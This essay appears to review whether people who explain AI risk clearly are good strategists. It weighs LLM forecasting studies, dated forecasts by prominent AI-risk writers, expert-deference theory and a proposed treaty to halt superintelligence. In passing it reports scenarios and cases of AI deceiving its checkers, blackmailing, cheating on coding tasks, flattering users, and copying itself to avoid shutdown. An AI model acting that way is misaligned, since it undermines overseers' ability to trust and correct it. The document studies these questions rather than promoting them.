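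In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) gave people and language models a harder task, predicting which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The projects were still raising money in the fall of 2025, and a language model wrote an anonymous 500-word summary of each. The people were 346 managers, who each compared three pairs of projects, and three investors with MBA training, who each ranked all 30.

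The researchers measured accuracy with a rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one. They also calculated how much money a forecaster's five favorite projects raised, as a share of what the five most successful projects raised.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Money captured by top five picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best language model) | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
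| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| 346 managers combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | under 50% |
| Random guessing | 0 | 50% | 19% |

The best model clearly beat the managers' combined ranking. Its lead over the best investor was also large, but with only 30 projects it fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.063). The best investor had a much better overall ranking than the managers but would have made worse investments, because the managers put more of the biggest successes near the top. An adviser who must pick a few options from many needs to be right about the best ones, and an overall accuracy score may not show this.

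Csaszar and colleagues also compared the models' accuracy with their scores on standard tests. Accuracy had almost no relationship with scores on a test of broad academic knowledge, but it had a clear relationship, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.57, with scores on a much harder test that requires expert reasoning over several steps. This resembles the complaint that Tetlock's political experts knew many facts but not necessarily how their subjects worked. The comparison included only 19 models, so the result is worth investigating further but is not yet reliable.

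The outcome in this tournament was money raised, which depends on persuasion. People back a Kickstarter project after reading its page and watching its video, usually before the product exists. A forecaster who correctly predicted that a useless gadget would appeal to the public would get full credit. That scoring is right for testing predictions of what an audience will pay for, but money raised is weak evidence of whether the product will work or the company will last. Hu and Ma found that investors funded enthusiastic founders whose startups then did worse than others.

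Predicting how ventures will turn out is also only part of strategy. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introduction to a 2026 journal issue, sorts strategic questions into four levels: what will happen if things continue, what will happen if we take a familiar action, what would happen if we tried something new to us, and what new way of seeing the problem would make a desired result possible. The Kickstarter tournament tested people and models on the first and easiest level, where someone else has already chosen the plan. Gary and Wood's students had to set their own prices and deal with the results, so their task belongs on the second level. None of the studies with measured outcomes compares people on the hardest level, where a strategist must find an option that nobody has considered.

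### Testing knowledge and judging talk

When researchers checked people's beliefs about cause and effect against something other than an audience's opinion, they mostly found that understanding helps. Gary and Wood scored their students' beliefs against the simulation's equations. Camuffo's founders had to test their theories on customers, who could refuse to buy. The people in Pfeffer and Sutton's meetings faced no such test, and the judges in Nigeria had only the written plans and their own opinions to go on.

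The sugar factory study is an exception, because Berry and Broadbent did test what people knew. They found that instruction improved people's answers but not their control of the factory. Gary and Wood's students, by contrast, ran their companies better after receiving a map of causes and effects. The map may have helped because it showed which decisions affected which results, so students could use it each time they chose a price. People in the sugar factory study had to apply what they had heard to output that changed on every turn. This difference would also explain why instruction started to help people in the sugar factory study once they had to talk through their decisions. Knowledge seems to improve decisions when people apply it while they are deciding.

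The studies also differ in how predictable the outcomes were, which could explain much of the pattern. Simulations have fixed rules and give results within hours, whereas a small business in Nigeria can fail because of an illness or a change in import rules. Even a perfect test of the founders' causal knowledge might have predicted little about where their businesses would be in three years. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to test people's knowledge, measure the impression the same people make on an audience, and have them all face the same decisions.

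Gary and Wood's task would suit such a study. Before the final runs, each student could explain the market to classmates, who would rate the explanation for clarity. Suppose, as a guess, that these ratings correlated at 0.5 with the questionnaire scores and were related to performance only through those scores. Given the correlation of 0.40 between questionnaire scores and performance, the clearer of two students would perform better about 56% of the time, compared with 63% for the one with the higher questionnaire score. The clarity ratings would therefore improve on chance by about half as much as the questionnaire. Outside the laboratory, researchers could compare the ratings of stock analysts' written reports with the returns on their recommendations.

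## Forecasts and recommendations of influential writers on AI risk

No study has compared how clearly people explain AI risk with how well their advice turns out. But several influential writers have published an explanation of the danger, forecasts with dates, and a directional recommendation (advice on a broad course, such as halting a technology, slowing it down or leading its development). Readers can use the four cases here to see whether clear explainers agree and how much of their record can be checked in late 2026. Because all four are famous, they can't show how well clear explainers do in general.

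### One danger and opposed directions

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explain the danger in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Companies train an AI by adjusting billions of numbers until its behavior scores well, rather than writing its goals themselves. Evolution shaped humans in a similar way, and nobody could have predicted from it that people would love ice cream. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an AI's mature preferences will be "practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own" (quoted in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025, which rejects the argument). They argue that an AI more powerful than humanity would then kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences, and that engineers would get only one try because nobody would survive a failed one. They want governments to stop the work everywhere.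 In a 2023 article in Time, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs and said that countries should be willing to bomb a data center that broke it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. By his estimate, bigger computers and better algorithms each roughly triple the effective computing power behind the best models every year. Four years of such growth took models from roughly a preschooler's ability to that of a bright high school student. He infers that another jump of that size would produce AI that can do AI research by about 2027. Many millions of automated researchers could then make a decade of progress in algorithms in a year or less. He worries about losing control of such systems and about China stealing them or building them first. He wants the United States to secure its labs, build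 the data centers at home or in allied countries, and keep a large enough lead to slow down when safety requires it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, wrote the scenario *AI 2027* with four co-authors in April 2025. In it, a company automates coding and then research, its AI learns to deceive the people checking it, and the company must decide whether to slow down with a Chinese rival close behind. The scenario has two endings, and Kokotajlo and his co-authors said neither was a recommendation. They have since called for a pause or a substantial slowdown, ideally an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

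Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies building the most advanced AI. In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he accepts that training can produce dangerous goals, and he also covers biological weapons, dictatorship and mass unemployment. But he argues that stopping AI development is unworkable because other companies and authoritarian governments would carry on. He recommends building carefully, with research into what goes on inside the models, laws that force companies to disclose risks, and limits on selling advanced chips to China.

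All four accounts are easy to follow and restate. They also overlap a good deal, since every one of these writers thinks that AI could soon surpass people and that present methods don't guarantee control over it. The recommendations depend on other things:

| Writers | Direction | What would have to be true for it to be the best course |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Halt everywhere | Nobody can make such AI safe in time, and governments can find and stop secret projects |
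| Aschenbrenner | Lead | Rivals can't steal the models, and the leader would really spend its lead on safety |
| AI 2027 authors | Pause, then agree internationally | Rivals would join in or stay behind, and the extra time would produce better safety methods |
| Amodei | Build carefully | Others wouldn't stop, and a careful company improves standards more than it speeds up the race |

An explanation of how training produces unwanted goals helps a reader assess some of the safety conditions in the last column, but not Chinese espionage or whether a treaty would hold. A reader who finds all four accounts equally clear can't use clarity to choose among halting, leading and building carefully.

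A government has to decide whether to permit the next large training run, and the four writers give different answers. Their recommendations may otherwise be less opposed than they look, since Aschenbrenner wants a lead partly so that the leader can slow down, and Amodei supports regulation.

Yudkowsky's own recommendations conflict in the same way. By the mid-2000s he was explaining the danger of a badly designed superintelligence, and he planned for his institute to build a safe one first. He now wants nobody to build one. He can fairly say that the situation changed, but readers who trusted his explanation in 2005 would have supported a different plan from readers who trust it today.

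People who share Yudkowsky's view of the danger can also disagree with him about how to express it. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked for the funder Open Philanthropy, writes in *lukeprog's quick takes* that he has thought since 2010 that if anyone builds superintelligence under anything like current conditions, everyone will probably die or lose nearly all power. He denies that appearances are the main reason he and others like him speak more cautiously than Yudkowsky.

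### How the AI 2027 forecasts have done

*AI 2027* is a scenario with many numerical predictions that others can check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, compared its predictions for 2025 with what happened. They found that progress on the quantitative measures ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July, with more data, they raised this to about 75%. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule, such as that coding agents would work like employees and that personal assistants would struggle to find users.

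The accuracy of the individual forecasts varies widely. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score reached 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13. OpenAI's annual revenue rate reached about $20 billion, above the forecast of $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion by October 2025, four months later than the leading company's did in the scenario.

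The grade Lifland and Kokotajlo gave their own predictions depends on the method. Averaging over categories of prediction gave figures between 58% and 66%, while averaging over single predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the first method, though it was less flattering. They also reported an error in a graph they had originally shared, and one grade depends on whether the error is corrected. The length of coding task that AI can complete 80% of the time grew at 1.04 times the pace of a corrected central forecast, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph. Lifland and Kokotajlo seem mostly to have avoided grading themselves generously.

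The later forecasts changed a lot in nine months. They concern several milestones. An "automated coder" is AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. A "superhuman AI researcher" is a more demanding milestone, reached when a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI.

| Date in 2026 | Forecast |
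|---|---|
| February | At 65% of the scenario's pace, and allowing for slower growth in computing, the climb from automated coding to superintelligence runs from mid-2028 to mid-2030 |
| April | Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August | Dates get slightly earlier; Kokotajlo gives even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November | All the authors think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown |

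Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, attributed the April change largely to faster progress in coding than they had expected. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, were somewhat more confident because they had found better methods. Three months later they were badly surprised. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to a figure that high by November. If the estimate is right, a forecast of 4% gets a Brier score of 0.92, far worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

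These writers expected too much in early 2025 and too little in August 2026. Errors in both directions are some evidence that they don't always favor dramatic forecasts. They also changed their minds quickly and in public, as the better forecasters in Tetlock's studies did. But the November forecast depends heavily on one report about one company. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If AI's share of the cause stays at 80% and the causes multiply, AI's own contribution could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.4 times. A contribution of 1.2 times would have been much less surprising.

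The authors also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Nobody can score that forecast until the end of 2027, and even a good score would not show that a pause was the right advice. The call for a pause also rests on the claim that companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe, and the grading covered no claims of that kind.

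Selection also affects this evidence. Kokotajlo had an audience in 2025 partly because his 2021 essay forecasting the next five years of AI had looked fairly accurate. Other people published forecasts in 2021 too, and readers have forgotten most of the ones that failed. The essay is therefore weaker evidence of forecasting skill than the same success by a forecaster chosen in advance, though its success was not necessarily luck.

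### Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's dates

Aschenbrenner called it strikingly plausible that AI would do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, now expects much the same that year. Aschenbrenner also expected some form of government-run AI project by 2027 or 2028. Both of his forecasts are still open in late 2026. His forecast that models would outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026 is hard to grade because he named no test and graduates do many kinds of work.

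If Aschenbrenner's date proves right, his forecast and the one in AI 2027 will both have been good, but the forecasters will still disagree about what to do. Aschenbrenner saw a short timeline as a reason to hurry and secure the lead, while Lifland and colleagues see it as a reason to stop. They think China could probably steal the recipe for training such a system in the near future, and perhaps the model itself. This counts against Aschenbrenner's plan as things stand, because a lead that a rival can copy gives little time for safety. He would answer that this is why he called in 2024 for much tighter security.

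Whether Amodei's forecasts can be scored depends on how he worded them. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he wrote that powerful AI, smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer, so nothing that happened in 2026 could have proved him wrong. In March 2025 he made a bolder forecast, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. By October 2025 he was saying that the 90% figure held inside Anthropic and at some of its customers. His original remark didn't make clear whether he meant code in general, in which case he was too early, or code at the companies furthest ahead, in which case he was nearly right. In May 2025 he also warned that AI could remove half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, a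 period that runs to 2030.

METR's report offers mixed evidence on the case for building AI carefully. Anthropic, which Amodei founded in order to be careful, appears to be speeding up fastest, and this fits the critics' complaint that a careful company still adds to the competition. His defenders can reply that the public knows about the acceleration partly because Anthropic publishes figures on how much of its research is now done by AI. Nobody knows what the field would look like without the company.

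### Yudkowsky's forecasts and the 2022 review

Yudkowsky and Soares don't give a date for superintelligence because they think it is easier to predict where AI development ends than when it gets there. Their central forecast is that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone dies. This forecast would be proven wrong if people survived, but it can't be confirmed, because no one would be alive to do so. If governments follow their advice and no one builds superintelligence this way, the forecast will remain untested.

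That leaves his earlier forecasts. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, reviewed them in 2022 in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, after Yudkowsky had begun to write as though human extinction were almost certain. He gave six examples:

1. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology able to destroy the planet would arrive by 2010.
2. In 2001 he expected his own small team's AI to surpass humans at some point between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.
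3. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he pictured a small team working in a basement, with little computing power, whose AI would rewrite itself and abruptly transform the world.
4. By the early 2010s he put the chance of doom at around 50%, on arguments that Garfinkel thinks still had large gaps.
5. He leaned on mathematical arguments about consistent preferences that, in Garfinkel's view, imply little about how real AI will behave.
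6. He had not publicly taken these mistakes into account.

Garfinkel concluded that the record was "at best fairly mixed" and showed a tendency toward dramatic, overconfident views. He accepted that AI risk deserves great attention, but objected to how much weight people gave one man's estimate.

The first two forecasts failed, though the 2001 text presented its date as only a guess. The third looks wrong about computing power, since today's models need enormous amounts of it. People still disagree about whether progress will become abrupt near the end. Hanson, for his part, had praised a project to type common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, and that project led nowhere. The fourth and fifth examples are disagreements about arguments, so a reader who accepts the arguments won't count them as errors.

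Garfinkel acknowledged cherry-picking his examples and explained how in a later comment on *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. He had read old papers and mailing lists out of interest in the field's history, formed the impression that a dramatic and confident belief had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's work, and written down the first examples that came to mind. He then doubted that he could show they were representative and dropped that claim. He said that in a second version he would either defend his conclusion about how far to trust Yudkowsky or leave it out, and that he might remove the example about consistent preferences. A list of Yudkowsky's failed forecasts can't show what share of his forecasts failed, since six failures out of twelve would produce the same list as six out of two hundred.

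He stood by the rest. Some had objected that anyone's teenage opinions look foolish. He replied that few teenagers conclude that a technology is about to kill everyone, start an organization and spend years working on it. He also thought the old forecast was too similar to the new one to ignore. And he argued that the first person to take an idea seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of it, since overconfidence can lead someone to adopt an idea early.

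Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, gave the strongest defense of Yudkowsky. He argued that people who predict next year's elections can build up clean track records, but anyone who opens up a new subject will have a mixed one, and that most people with cleaner records never made a large claim. Ngo also pointed out that the effective altruism community, whose members try to work out how to do the most good, had moved strongly toward Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade. He agreed that Yudkowsky is overconfident, and proposed correcting for this while still taking the general direction of his views seriously.

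Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, answered that exact probabilities matter to anyone making decisions. For example, a funder might be considering whether to support work on preventing engineered pandemics. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, a figure Shah had heard attributed to Yudkowsky, that work matters in only one future out of 10,000. If the chance is under 50%, the work matters in more than half of them, which makes it several thousand times more valuable.

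Ngo thought the best test of an adviser would be how well their past recommendations would have worked out, with forecasts only a proxy. Shah agreed in principle but thought this test nearly impossible to carry out. He roughly guessed that past recommendations score 7 out of 10 as a guide to future impact but 1 out of 10 for ease of judging, while stated beliefs score 3 as a guide and 5 for ease. The difficulty Shah described explains why so much of the argument about Yudkowsky's advice has been about his forecasts.

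One dated forecast counts in Yudkowsky's favor. In late 2021 he gave at least a 16% chance that by the end of 2025 AI would be capable of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher who expected smoother progress, settled on 8%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores. Both men had thought this unlikely, but Yudkowsky was less wrong, with a Brier score of at most 0.71 against Christiano's 0.85. This is a single question, and his admirers remember it because it supports their view of him, as his critics do with his nanotechnology forecast.

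Barnett and colleagues run Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate work, and say critics have told them their work will destroy the world. They make a more basic complaint, that Yudkowsky and Soares never predicted today's language models or how easily companies would make them behave in a friendly way, and that the two explain each new finding afterwards. The book's online appendix offers cases of AI blackmailing people, cheating on coding tasks and flattering users as signs of alien motives. Barnett and colleagues reply that humans do all these things.

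Readers who defended the book answered that some dangers would appear only in very capable systems, so their absence today proves little. One added that motives needn't be alien to be dangerous, since a selfish superintelligent human would be dangerous too. Both answers seem right. But if a theory makes no predictions about present systems, its authors can't get credit as forecasters either, so readers have to judge it on the argument alone.

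### Dai's five criticisms of strategy

Wei Dai's disagreement with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen over whether good explainers are good strategists began with a comment on *The problem of graceful deference*, in which Dai listed five mistakes he thought Yudkowsky had made.

The first was to try to win through technology, by building safe superintelligence before anyone else, without worrying enough that this would inspire others to try. Benson-Tilsen replied that Yudkowsky had also done more than anyone for the alternative of persuading the world not to build it, because the people now attempting that came mostly from the community Yudkowsky created. Benson-Tilsen said he was "pretty confident" of this, but not extremely confident.

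Dai's second criticism was that Yudkowsky thought a small team could win the race while also having to make its AI safe. His third was that Yudkowsky overestimated how fast people would solve the underlying problems. These included decision theory, which Yudkowsky worked on himself and which Dai considers far from solved some 16 years later. Benson-Tilsen didn't defend either judgment. He stressed that the questions are so hard that mastering even one could take a career, which helps explain the slow progress but doesn't justify Yudkowsky's estimate.

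Fourth, Dai held Yudkowsky largely responsible for other people's excessive trust in him, because he wrote so confidently and didn't push back against that trust. Benson-Tilsen was open to criticism of the confident style. Garfinkel was kinder than Dai about whether Yudkowsky pushed back, crediting him in a review with explaining his reasons at length and often warning against deference.

The last criticism was that he still concentrates on one danger, takeover by an AI with the wrong goals, and neglects many others. His defenders could use Shah's arithmetic to reply that someone nearly certain of a takeover should devote little effort to other dangers, so his narrow focus is a mistake only if he is wrong to be so certain.

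The second and third of Dai's criticisms are about forecasts, and the fifth depends on a forecast. Only the first is plainly about choosing a direction. His list is therefore weaker support than it first seems for his distinction between explaining a problem and choosing what to do about it. Much of the list suggests that a good explainer made bad forecasts, which led to bad plans.

Dai says he made these arguments in posts and comments at the time, which answers the charge of hindsight but not the charge of selection. His list contains no good calls, although an obvious one is Yudkowsky's decision to treat AI as a serious danger two decades before most governments did. Benson-Tilsen complained that Dai was comparing Yudkowsky with an ideal version of him, when he should have compared the world with one that had no Yudkowsky in it. Benson-Tilsen's comparison is useful for judging how grateful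 to be to Yudkowsky, but a reader deciding whether to take his next piece of advice needs to compare him with the other advisers available.

### Whether the warnings sped up AI

Some people doubt that Yudkowsky has made the world better. One commenter in the same thread thought a main effect of his work was to draw talented young people into building AI.

There is good evidence that the warnings helped to start companies, as people who feared that others would build AI carelessly set out to build it themselves. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) report in *Ego, fear and money*, which drew on more than 80 interviews, that in 2010 Yudkowsky introduced Demis Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel, whose firm put about $2.25 million into DeepMind and became its first major backer. Elon Musk invested after Hassabis pointed out that a dangerous AI could follow people to Mars. Musk later helped to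 found OpenAI, convinced that Google's Larry Page took the danger too lightly. Dario Amodei and others left OpenAI because they thought it had become too commercial, and founded Anthropic in 2021 to build AI under tight controls. Within about two years, Anthropic had accepted $6 billion in investment from Amazon and Google.

Alton reports in *The end is nigh* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start the company. Altman had some reason to tease a critic by crediting him, but Yudkowsky regards OpenAI's launch as a disaster.

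It is much less certain how much difference this made. In the fall of 2012, Geoffrey Hinton and two students showed that a neural network could recognize everyday objects with surprising accuracy. Baidu offered them $12 million. They held an auction instead, and Google won at $44 million against Baidu and Microsoft, DeepMind having dropped out early. None of the big bidders needed a warning about superintelligence to see the commercial value. Without Yudkowsky, the same technology might have arrived a little later, developed by people who had never thought about the danger. Some of his defenders consider the actual outcome better for that reason.

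Benson-Tilsen asked who had said in 2006 or 2010 that explaining the danger of AI would mostly recruit people to build it. A commenter cited Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a vengeful future AI that someone posted on LessWrong in 2010. Yudkowsky's alarmed reaction made it famous, but that is a weak basis for predicting billions of dollars of investment. A better precedent is from 1939, when Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and the United States went on to build one. Dai had also argued early on that announcing a plan to build superintelligence would encourage rivals, which is a narrower claim than saying that warnings would.

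A bad outcome is only modest evidence of a bad decision. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reader thinks Yudkowsky is equally likely to be a good or a poor strategist, and that on a problem this hard, good strategists' plans fail half the time and poor strategists' plans fail 80% of the time. Learning that his plan failed should lower the reader's confidence that he is a good strategist from 50% to about 38%. That figure would fall further if he had ignored a clear warning, so what people like Dai wrote at the time matters. It also isn't settled that the plan failed. If governments do restrict AI in the next few years, the movement he started will deserve some of the credit.

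### What structured argument changed

These disputes may persist only because people conduct them in essays and comment threads. Two projects by the Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock helped found, tested what happens when people who disagree argue carefully and at length.

Ezra Karger and colleagues ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 and described it in a 2025 journal article. The 89 superforecasters and 80 experts who took part spent months estimating the chance of various disasters, first alone and then in teams. They could win prizes for persuasive rationales as well as for accuracy. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, and months of argument barely narrowed the gap.

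The institute scored the tournament's short-term questions in 2025. Overall, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate, and accuracy was not strongly related to worry about extinction. Both groups underestimated AI progress. On four tests of AI ability, including the mathematics olympiad, the experts had given an average probability of about 25% to what happened, and the superforecasters about 10%. For the olympiad gold by 2025, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%, so Yudkowsky's 16% was better than either group's. The superforecasters' underestimate is a reason for them to raise their estimates of the risk, but it doesn't show by how much, because someone can expect very capable AI soon and still expect companies to keep it under control.

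Josh Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) ran a smaller but more in-depth study, an adversarial collaboration in which 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics worked together for eight weeks to find out why they disagreed. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the skeptics' was 0.12%. Neither group moved much toward the other.

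Participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was an independent evaluator such as METR concluding that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected that learning whether this had happened would close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap.

Poor explanation does not seem to have caused the disagreement. The researchers found moderate evidence against the two sides having misunderstood each other's arguments. Both groups expected broadly similar things before 2030 but disagreed about what would come later, on questions such as how quickly society adapts and how much to trust a long theoretical argument. Their forecasts were much closer for a wider range of harms over the next thousand years, including a collapse in population or widespread misery, with medians of 40% for the worried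 group and 30% for the skeptics.

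## How much weight to give a recommendation

Eight weeks of careful argument did little to narrow the disagreement between people who worry about AI and skeptics, so a reader who spends a few evenings on the question probably won't settle it alone. Most readers will have to defer on at least part of it, which means taking someone's view without checking the reasons. In *Deferring*, Cotton-Barratt (2022) distinguishes deferring because you think the other person knows better from deferring because you have agreed to go along. An employee can follow a manager's plan without believing it is the best one, but a reader who adopts a stranger's view of AI needs some reason to think the stranger knows better.

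### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can, without becoming an expert, choose between two experts who contradict each other. The philosopher John Hardwig had described a layperson's trust in experts as blind. Goldman thought novices could sometimes do better and listed five kinds of evidence they might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records.

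Novices reading a clear essay can't check most of the premises in an expert's argument or easily tell how strongly those premises support the conclusion. A debate gives them something else to judge by. If Ana answers every point Ben makes, while Ben leaves most of hers unanswered, a novice has some reason to think Ana knows more, even if the novice can't judge her answers. Goldman warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. A single essay is also less useful than a debate, because the writer chooses which objections to answer.

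Agreement among experts looks like stronger evidence, but it depends on how they came to agree. Suppose Ana believes 80% of the true claims in her field and 40% of the false ones. A novice who starts at even odds on some claim should be 67% sure of it after learning that Ana believes it. If Ben is just as reliable and reached his view independently, his agreement raises this to 80%. If Ben believes whatever Ana believes, his agreement adds nothing, and neither would the agreement of a thousand people like him. Goldman showed that Ben's agreement is extra evidence only if

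P(Ben believes it, given that Ana does and it is true) > P(Ben believes it, given that Ana does and it is false)

Ben can meet this condition even after studying Ana's reasons. If he sometimes catches her mistakes, he might agree with her 90% of the time when she is right and 70% of the time when she is wrong. His agreement would then raise the novice's confidence that Ana is right from 67% to 72%.

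Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions is not true in general and that his proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. If people tended to choose reliable leaders, for example, a large following would be evidence that the leader is reliable. Whether they do varies by field, and on StockTwits the skilled users had fewer followers than the rest. Many people who work on AI risk first learned about it from Yudkowsky's essays, so their opinions are not fully independent evidence, and agreement from someone who started out as a skeptic is stronger evidence.

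Appraisals include degrees, licenses and the opinions of other specialists. Goldman treats them as another form of agreement, because certifiers approve people who have learned the methods and facts the certifiers consider basic. A whole profession can therefore have impressive credentials and doubtful expertise, as the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued about mental health professionals in 1994. Specialists in machine learning can confirm that a writer describes training correctly, but they have no comparable way to certify that someone chooses well between a treaty and a race.

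Evidence of bias is often easier to get. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of that gap may be because companies paid for studies of drugs they already expected to do well. In AI, people on every side have interests. Amodei's company earns money from the course he recommends, while a nonprofit that warns about AI could lose donors if people stopped worrying. Goldman considers bias across a whole field a more serious problem, because a novice then has trouble finding an unbiased expert for comparison.

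Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Ordinary people can't work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there that day can see whether the astronomers were right. Someone who can't repair an air conditioner can still tell whether it works after the mechanic leaves. Experts with proven records can also train other people or vouch for them, which extends the evidence to experts whose records nobody has checked. Goldman admits that novices seldom have access to a record. A juror, for instance, can't investigate the expert witnesses.

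When the results of advice take years to appear, much of an adviser's track record doesn't exist yet. Nobody has experience guiding the world through the arrival of superintelligence, for example, so readers mostly have short-term forecasts to check. They can also look up what a writer stands to gain or lose, find out where the writer's supporters got their opinions, and read the writer's replies to critics. A reader without training can notice that a writer has ignored the most common objection for ten years, but it often takes expertise to tell a good reply from a confident one. These checks are therefore better for ruling out bad advisers than for identifying the best one.

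### What clarity is worth by the end of the chain

Suppose clarity correlates at 0.3 with forecasting accuracy. This is about what researchers found for the use of past cases and balanced reasoning in one forecasting tournament, and it is probably generous for clarity itself. Suppose also that accuracy correlates at 0.4 with the quality of people's decisions, which is purely an assumption. If nothing else links clarity to good decisions, the correlation between them is

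0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12

and the clearer of two writers is the better decider about 54% of the time. Choosing the clearest of ten writers doesn't help much more. On average, that writer would make better decisions than only about 57% of writers.

| Assumptions | Correlation between clarity and decision quality | Chance that the clearer of two writers is the better decider |
|---|---|---|
| The chain alone | 0.12 | 54% |
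| General ability also improves clarity and decisions, but not forecasts | 0.28 | 59% |
| General ability goes with all three | 0.20 | 56% |
| The chain alone, among the clearest tenth of writers | 0.05 | 51% |
| The chain alone, among the half of writers with the highest combined score for clarity and decisions | −0.37 | 37% |

A shared cause such as general ability raises the correlation. If ability correlates at 0.4 with both clarity and decision quality but is unrelated to forecasting accuracy, it adds 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, for a total of 0.28. That total is too high, because able people probably forecast better too, so the chain already includes part of ability's effect. If ability also correlates at 0.4 with forecasting accuracy, the total is 0.20.

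Selection lowers the correlation between clarity and good judgment. If only the clearest tenth of writers become well known, they differ too little in clarity for it to predict much about their decisions. If writers can become known for either clarity or good decisions, the correlation turns negative, as in the example of the writers on banking crises. But that requires an audience that can recognize good decisions, which is unlikely when results take decades, so the figures for the clearest tenth are probably more realistic for AI risk.

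A reader who knows nothing else about two advisers can reasonably pick the one who explains the problem more clearly, but almost any direct evidence of their judgment should override that choice. Under the same assumptions as the chain alone, a reader who compared the advisers' forecasting accuracy instead would pick the better decision-maker about 63% of the time.

### Taking one recommendation apart

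A clear explanation is more useful to a reader who credits it only to the part of the recommendation it supports. One example is the proposal to halt the development of superintelligence, which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out in detail for Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the scale of AI training and banned research leading toward superintelligence. People could keep using today's safe AI, and the halt would last until development could continue without the risk of catastrophe.

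The recommendation has four parts:

| Part | What has to be true | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Present methods can't reliably give a superintelligent AI safe goals | Experiments on current models, and replies to specialist critics |
| Forecast | Without a halt, someone will build such an AI before anyone can make it safe | Scored forecasts of AI progress, and other forecasters' estimates |
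| Claimed effect | An agreement would prevent this, even in secret, without causing something as bad | Results of earlier arms treaties, and tests of ways to detect hidden training |
| Values | Avoiding the danger is worth delaying the benefits and restricting research | The reader's own priorities, and those of the people who would bear the costs |

Yudkowsky and Soares mainly explain how training can produce goals that nobody wanted. If readers find that account clear and it holds up against critics, they should become more confident in the diagnosis. The account also somewhat supports the forecast, since it gives a reason to expect that safety will be hard. It is almost no evidence that a treaty would work.

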